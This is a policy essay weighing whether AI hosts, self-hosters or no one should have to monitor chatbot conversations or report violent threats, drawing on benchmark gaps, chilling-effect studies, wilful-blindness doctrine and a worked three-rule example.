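Knowledge, power, profit and an invitation to the public do not always go together, which weakens the argument. Apple profits from a service whose prompts it cannot read. A hobbyist who lets her neighbours use her model can read all their prompts but earns nothing. The owner of an exposed Ollama server has not invited anyone to use it. An employer that runs a model for 10,000 staff is a self-hoster, yet it can read their prompts and discipline them, and its server is not in a home. The argument therefore supports a duty that depends on what someone knows and can do, and whether they are a host is only a rough guide to that.

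### Why the harm might matter more than the machine

The simplest argument against treating hosted and self-hosted models differently is that the law should treat equally dangerous conduct equally. A man who plans a shooting is as dangerous to his victims with a model on his laptop as with ChatGPT. So if the law requires somebody to watch for him on ChatGPT, it should also require somebody to watch for him on the laptop. The policymakers who question Vasudeva seem to have something like this in mind.

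Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Criminal law already treats the two plans alike, because the planner commits the same crime whichever machine he uses. A duty to monitor or report applies to someone other than the planner. Banks must report customers' suspicious transactions, but nobody has to report the cash they keep at home, even though criminals also use cash.

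If the planner runs the model himself, a duty to report would require him to turn himself in. American courts would probably not enforce it. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court threw out a gambler's conviction for failing to register as a gambler, because registering would have given prosecutors evidence against him. The duty would work only if software watched the owner and alerted somebody else.

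The argument is more convincing when applied to the model's developer. If the harm is the same wherever the model runs, safeguards that remain in the weights after download, such as those from filtering the training data, are more valuable than safeguards that exist only on a host's servers.

### Would dangerous users leave?

Another objection is that monitoring users will backfire, even if hosts can see more. Dangerous users have the most to lose from monitoring, and they can switch to a model that nobody monitors. If they do, a duty on hosts will mainly affect harmless people. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* supports the premise that an alternative exists, because safeguards are much easier to strip from open-weight models. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly worries that teenagers may drift towards chatbots with fewer safeguards.

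How well monitoring works depends on how many planners leave for private machines. In the earlier invented example, a strict classifier and human reviewers referred 630 real planners and about 100 harmless people to the police. If half the planners left, the host would still scan the conversations of a billion people but would find 315 planners, and 76% of its referrals would be correct instead of 86%. If nine in ten left, it would find 63, and only 39% of its referrals would be correct.

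Whether people would leave depends partly on how good the alternatives are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a closed model first matched the scores of the best open-weight models. On 3 December, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps.

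| What was compared | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The first two rows come from *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI. The difference between public and private test results in *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because developers can train for tests whose questions they have seen.

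The best open-weight models do not fit on a home computer, however. Hegghammer (2026), in *Are local LLMs worth it?*, estimates that a machine able to run models such as Kimi K3 would cost £30,000 to £40,000. Hegghammer, an academic who works with jihadi propaganda, wanted to process it privately, so in 2024 he spent £1,500 on two used graphics cards. The strongest model they can run at a good speed is Qwen3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026.

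That model scores a surprisingly high 52 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index (*Qwen3.8 27B*). In June, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used nearly the same index to match an open-weight model with 51 points to GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March. By that measure, a model that runs on a home computer was about five months behind GPT-5.4. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that the real gap may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

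Everyday use supports the warning. Hegghammer thinks Qwen3.8 27B could do about 70% of the tasks he gives to AI agents, but he often can't tell in advance which ones, so he avoids it for urgent or important work. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* that the model, on its default setting, took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory.

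For displacement, though, how capable self-hosted models are matters more than how far they trail the newest models. A six-month lag may matter to a hacker competing with defenders who use the newest models, but someone who wants a companion for violent fantasies, or help with a manifesto, does not need the best model. If the benchmark scores are roughly right, a home computer with Hegghammer's two used graphics cards can now run a better model than any that ChatGPT offered when OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar in June 2025.

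### What people actually do

People are adopting open-weight models, but mostly without running them at home. In a survey of about 1,400 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% used open models. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text through OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. But OpenRouter passes requests to companies that run the models, so its customers are still using hosted models. Closed models still dominate everyday chatbot use, according to Business Standard (2026).

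Hegghammer himself went back to hosted models. He now uses an open-weight model from TensorX, a European host that promises to store nothing, and keeps Qwen3.8 27B for simple jobs such as fixing broken links in his notes.

Attackers also seem to have kept using hosted services so far. The New Republic reports that the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network, has documented at least five lone attackers who consulted AI chatbots beforehand. One was a 16-year-old in Finland who allegedly used ChatGPT for more than six months to plan a stabbing. Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account after her ban.

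This is weak evidence against displacement. Investigators are more likely to find out that an attacker used ChatGPT, which leaves records with a company, than that he used a model he ran at home and deleted. The attackers also had little reason to leave ChatGPT, since OpenAI seldom called the police. If a law made referrals routine and newspapers reported on them, more people would look for alternatives. Impulsive people and those who don't expect anyone to take them seriously would probably stay, but careful people, who may be the most dangerous, would switch.

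Users who leave one host will most likely move to another, because changing websites takes a minute and costs little. That is a reason to apply any duty to small hosts as well as large ones. Canada's Bill C-34 would cover small hosts only if cabinet designated them.

### Do people ask less when they think someone is watching?

Another assumption of the displacement argument is that monitoring harms the people who stay. One possible harm is a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful subjects because they fear someone is watching. Diab expects this if users believe a chatbot might report them.

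The best-known evidence comes from *Chilling Effects*, in which Penney (2016) compared how often people viewed 48 English Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013. That month, newspapers began to describe mass surveillance by America's National Security Agency, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. Penney chose articles that matched terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb", from a government list for monitoring social media. His data covered 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014.

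Average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Penney then used a regression to separate the sudden change in June from the longer trend. Fighting in Gaza twice sent huge numbers of readers to the page on Hamas, which distorted the totals. Without that page, views immediately dropped by nearly 25%, and the trend changed from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000.

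The evidence for a sudden drop seems stronger than the evidence for a lasting one. When Penney kept the Hamas article in the data, the immediate drop was over 30%, but the trend did not change significantly. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% that June, which leaves roughly ten percentage points that could be due to surveillance. Some of those may instead be due to the Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier, which probably drew unusual numbers of readers to articles on terrorism that spring.

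Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He treats this as a sign of avoidance, but it is below the scale's midpoint of 3.

Other studies that Penney describes found smaller effects or none. Marthews and Tucker found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms. Preibusch studied Bing searches and use of the anonymity tool Tor, and found that people changed their behaviour but the change "faded quickly". In an experiment on embarrassing disclosures, Hermstrüwer and Dickert found little sign of a chilling effect, though their participants may have been unusually willing to conform.

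The effect could be larger for chatbots, because a Wikipedia reader reveals only which page she opened, while a chatbot user may describe her marriage or her worst thoughts. It could also be smaller, since ChatGPT still has more than a billion users after months of news about OpenAI's reviewers, although the number of users can grow even while people avoid certain subjects. OpenAI could repeat Penney's test by counting conversations about depression or terrorism before and after February 2026, when the public learned that its staff had read Van Rootselaar's chats.

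### Should privacy depend on money and skill?

If monitoring makes people hold back, those who can run their own models avoid the effect. Hegghammer objects that private AI would then be "reserved for the rich", because everyone has an interest in private conversations with a model but only some people can afford the hardware and make it work. A rule that leaves privacy only to self-hosters would therefore favour people who are already better off.

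His own experience supports this. He had money, technical skill and two years to experiment, and was still disappointed with the result. He compares home models to solar panels on private roofs, which he thinks belong mostly to well-off families and produce power less efficiently than a large solar farm. A shared data centre also costs much less per user. The hosted open-weight model he uses most costs $0.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Claude Fable.

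A government could also achieve equality by monitoring everybody, but that would not improve anyone's privacy. Hegghammer instead wants hosts that offer strong models without keeping prompts. His argument therefore counts most against rules that would make such hosts impossible, such as a duty to scan every conversation and show suspicious ones to staff. It counts much less against a duty to report the few serious threats that a host's reviewers have already found, because that duty would take little privacy from ordinary users and the rich would gain little by avoiding it.

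### Is a host that cannot read prompts evading its duty?

Hosts that make themselves unable to read prompts offer the shared privacy that Hegghammer wants, but they also avoid the knowledge that would trigger a duty to report. A critic could compare them to a landlord who stops visiting a building because he suspects the tenants of wrongdoing.

Under American law, a person is wilfully blind if he believes that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids learning it. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), where a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated the company as if it knew about the patent.

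A host that seals its whole service does not clearly meet that test. It can be almost certain that some users are planning crimes, but it has no reason to suspect any particular user. It resembles a hotel that puts no cameras in its bedrooms, even though some guest will eventually commit a crime there. An ordinary host that told its reviewers to stop opening flagged accounts would be much closer to the fryer company, because each flag gives it a reason to suspect a specific person.

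A host that makes itself unable to read users' prompts may have mixed motives, since this protects users' privacy and also reduces the host's exposure to lawsuits. One sign of good faith is that the host gives up access to the prompts for every purpose. If it can read them to train models or choose advertisements, it can't credibly cite privacy as its reason for ignoring threats. Another sign is that it uses safeguards that don't require it to read prompts, such as refusals and automatic crisis messages. A host that does both is giving something up to respect its users' privacy, and the law should not treat it as if it had deliberately ignored threats.

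### One conversation under three rules

Suppose a man tells a model on Monday that he has bought a rifle and will attack his former workplace on Friday, and asks when most of the staff will be there. Whether anyone finds out depends on the monitoring rule and on whether the model is hosted or self-hosted.

| Rule | On an ordinary hosted chatbot | On a service whose host cannot read prompts | On his own laptop |
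|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must monitor | Yes, if software flags him and a reviewer believes him | Only if the host builds a way for alerts to get out | Only if he leaves the monitoring software running |
| Hosts must monitor | Yes, if software flags him and a reviewer believes him | Only if the host builds a way for alerts to get out | No |
| No one must monitor, but hosts must report what they learn | Yes, if the host chose to look or somebody complained | No, unless somebody who saw the chat reports him | No |

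A rule that everyone must monitor would find few extra attackers, because someone planning a murder has a strong reason to remove the monitoring software. The rule would mainly burden people who obey it. Hegghammer's computer, for example, would presumably raise an alarm whenever he worked on jihadi texts. Private homes have no trained reviewers, so either the police would receive unchecked alerts, of which about one in a thousand was correct in the invented example, or strangers would have to read conversations from people's homes.

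A monitoring duty that applied only to hosts would change little on ChatGPT, where OpenAI already scans for violence. The gain would come from hosts that can read prompts but do not monitor them. Services whose hosts cannot read prompts would have to give up that protection or shut down, and hosts that store nothing would at least have to show flagged conversations to a reviewer. Detection would also be unreliable. Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes similar problems with state laws on suicide. The laws are unclear about what counts as evidence-based, software struggles with indirect statements, and the safety requirements increasingly conflict with privacy rules.

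Under a duty to report without a duty to monitor, OpenAI would have to call the police about this man once its reviewers had read the chat and found the threat credible. The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes a similar duty. People would review each case before a company referred it, and only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence would qualify. In less clear cases, companies could still decide whether to report, and they could direct a user in crisis to 988, the American crisis line.

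The drawback is that a host can avoid reporting by monitoring less. The NYU proposal would partly remedy this by making companies publish and follow a policy on handling violent threats. Owen and Hayes worry that putting reporting first raises privacy concerns and neglects how companies design their chatbots. In this case, a well-designed chatbot would refuse to assist the man and urge him to seek help, but his colleagues would still need a warning.

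None of the rules guarantees that the police will reach him by Friday. Police1's *When AI sees a crisis but cannot call 911* notes that a chat service often has no reliable address for a user, who may be on hotel Wi-Fi or hiding his location. A paid account with a name and a bank card would help the police find him more than a free one would.

A duty to monitor would therefore lead hosts to find this man in two situations where a duty to report might not: when he uses a host that could read his messages but chose not to, and when he uses a sealed service. Finding him on the sealed service would require building a way to expose everyone else's conversations there, and he could still avoid detection by spending £1,500 on two used graphics cards to run a model himself.
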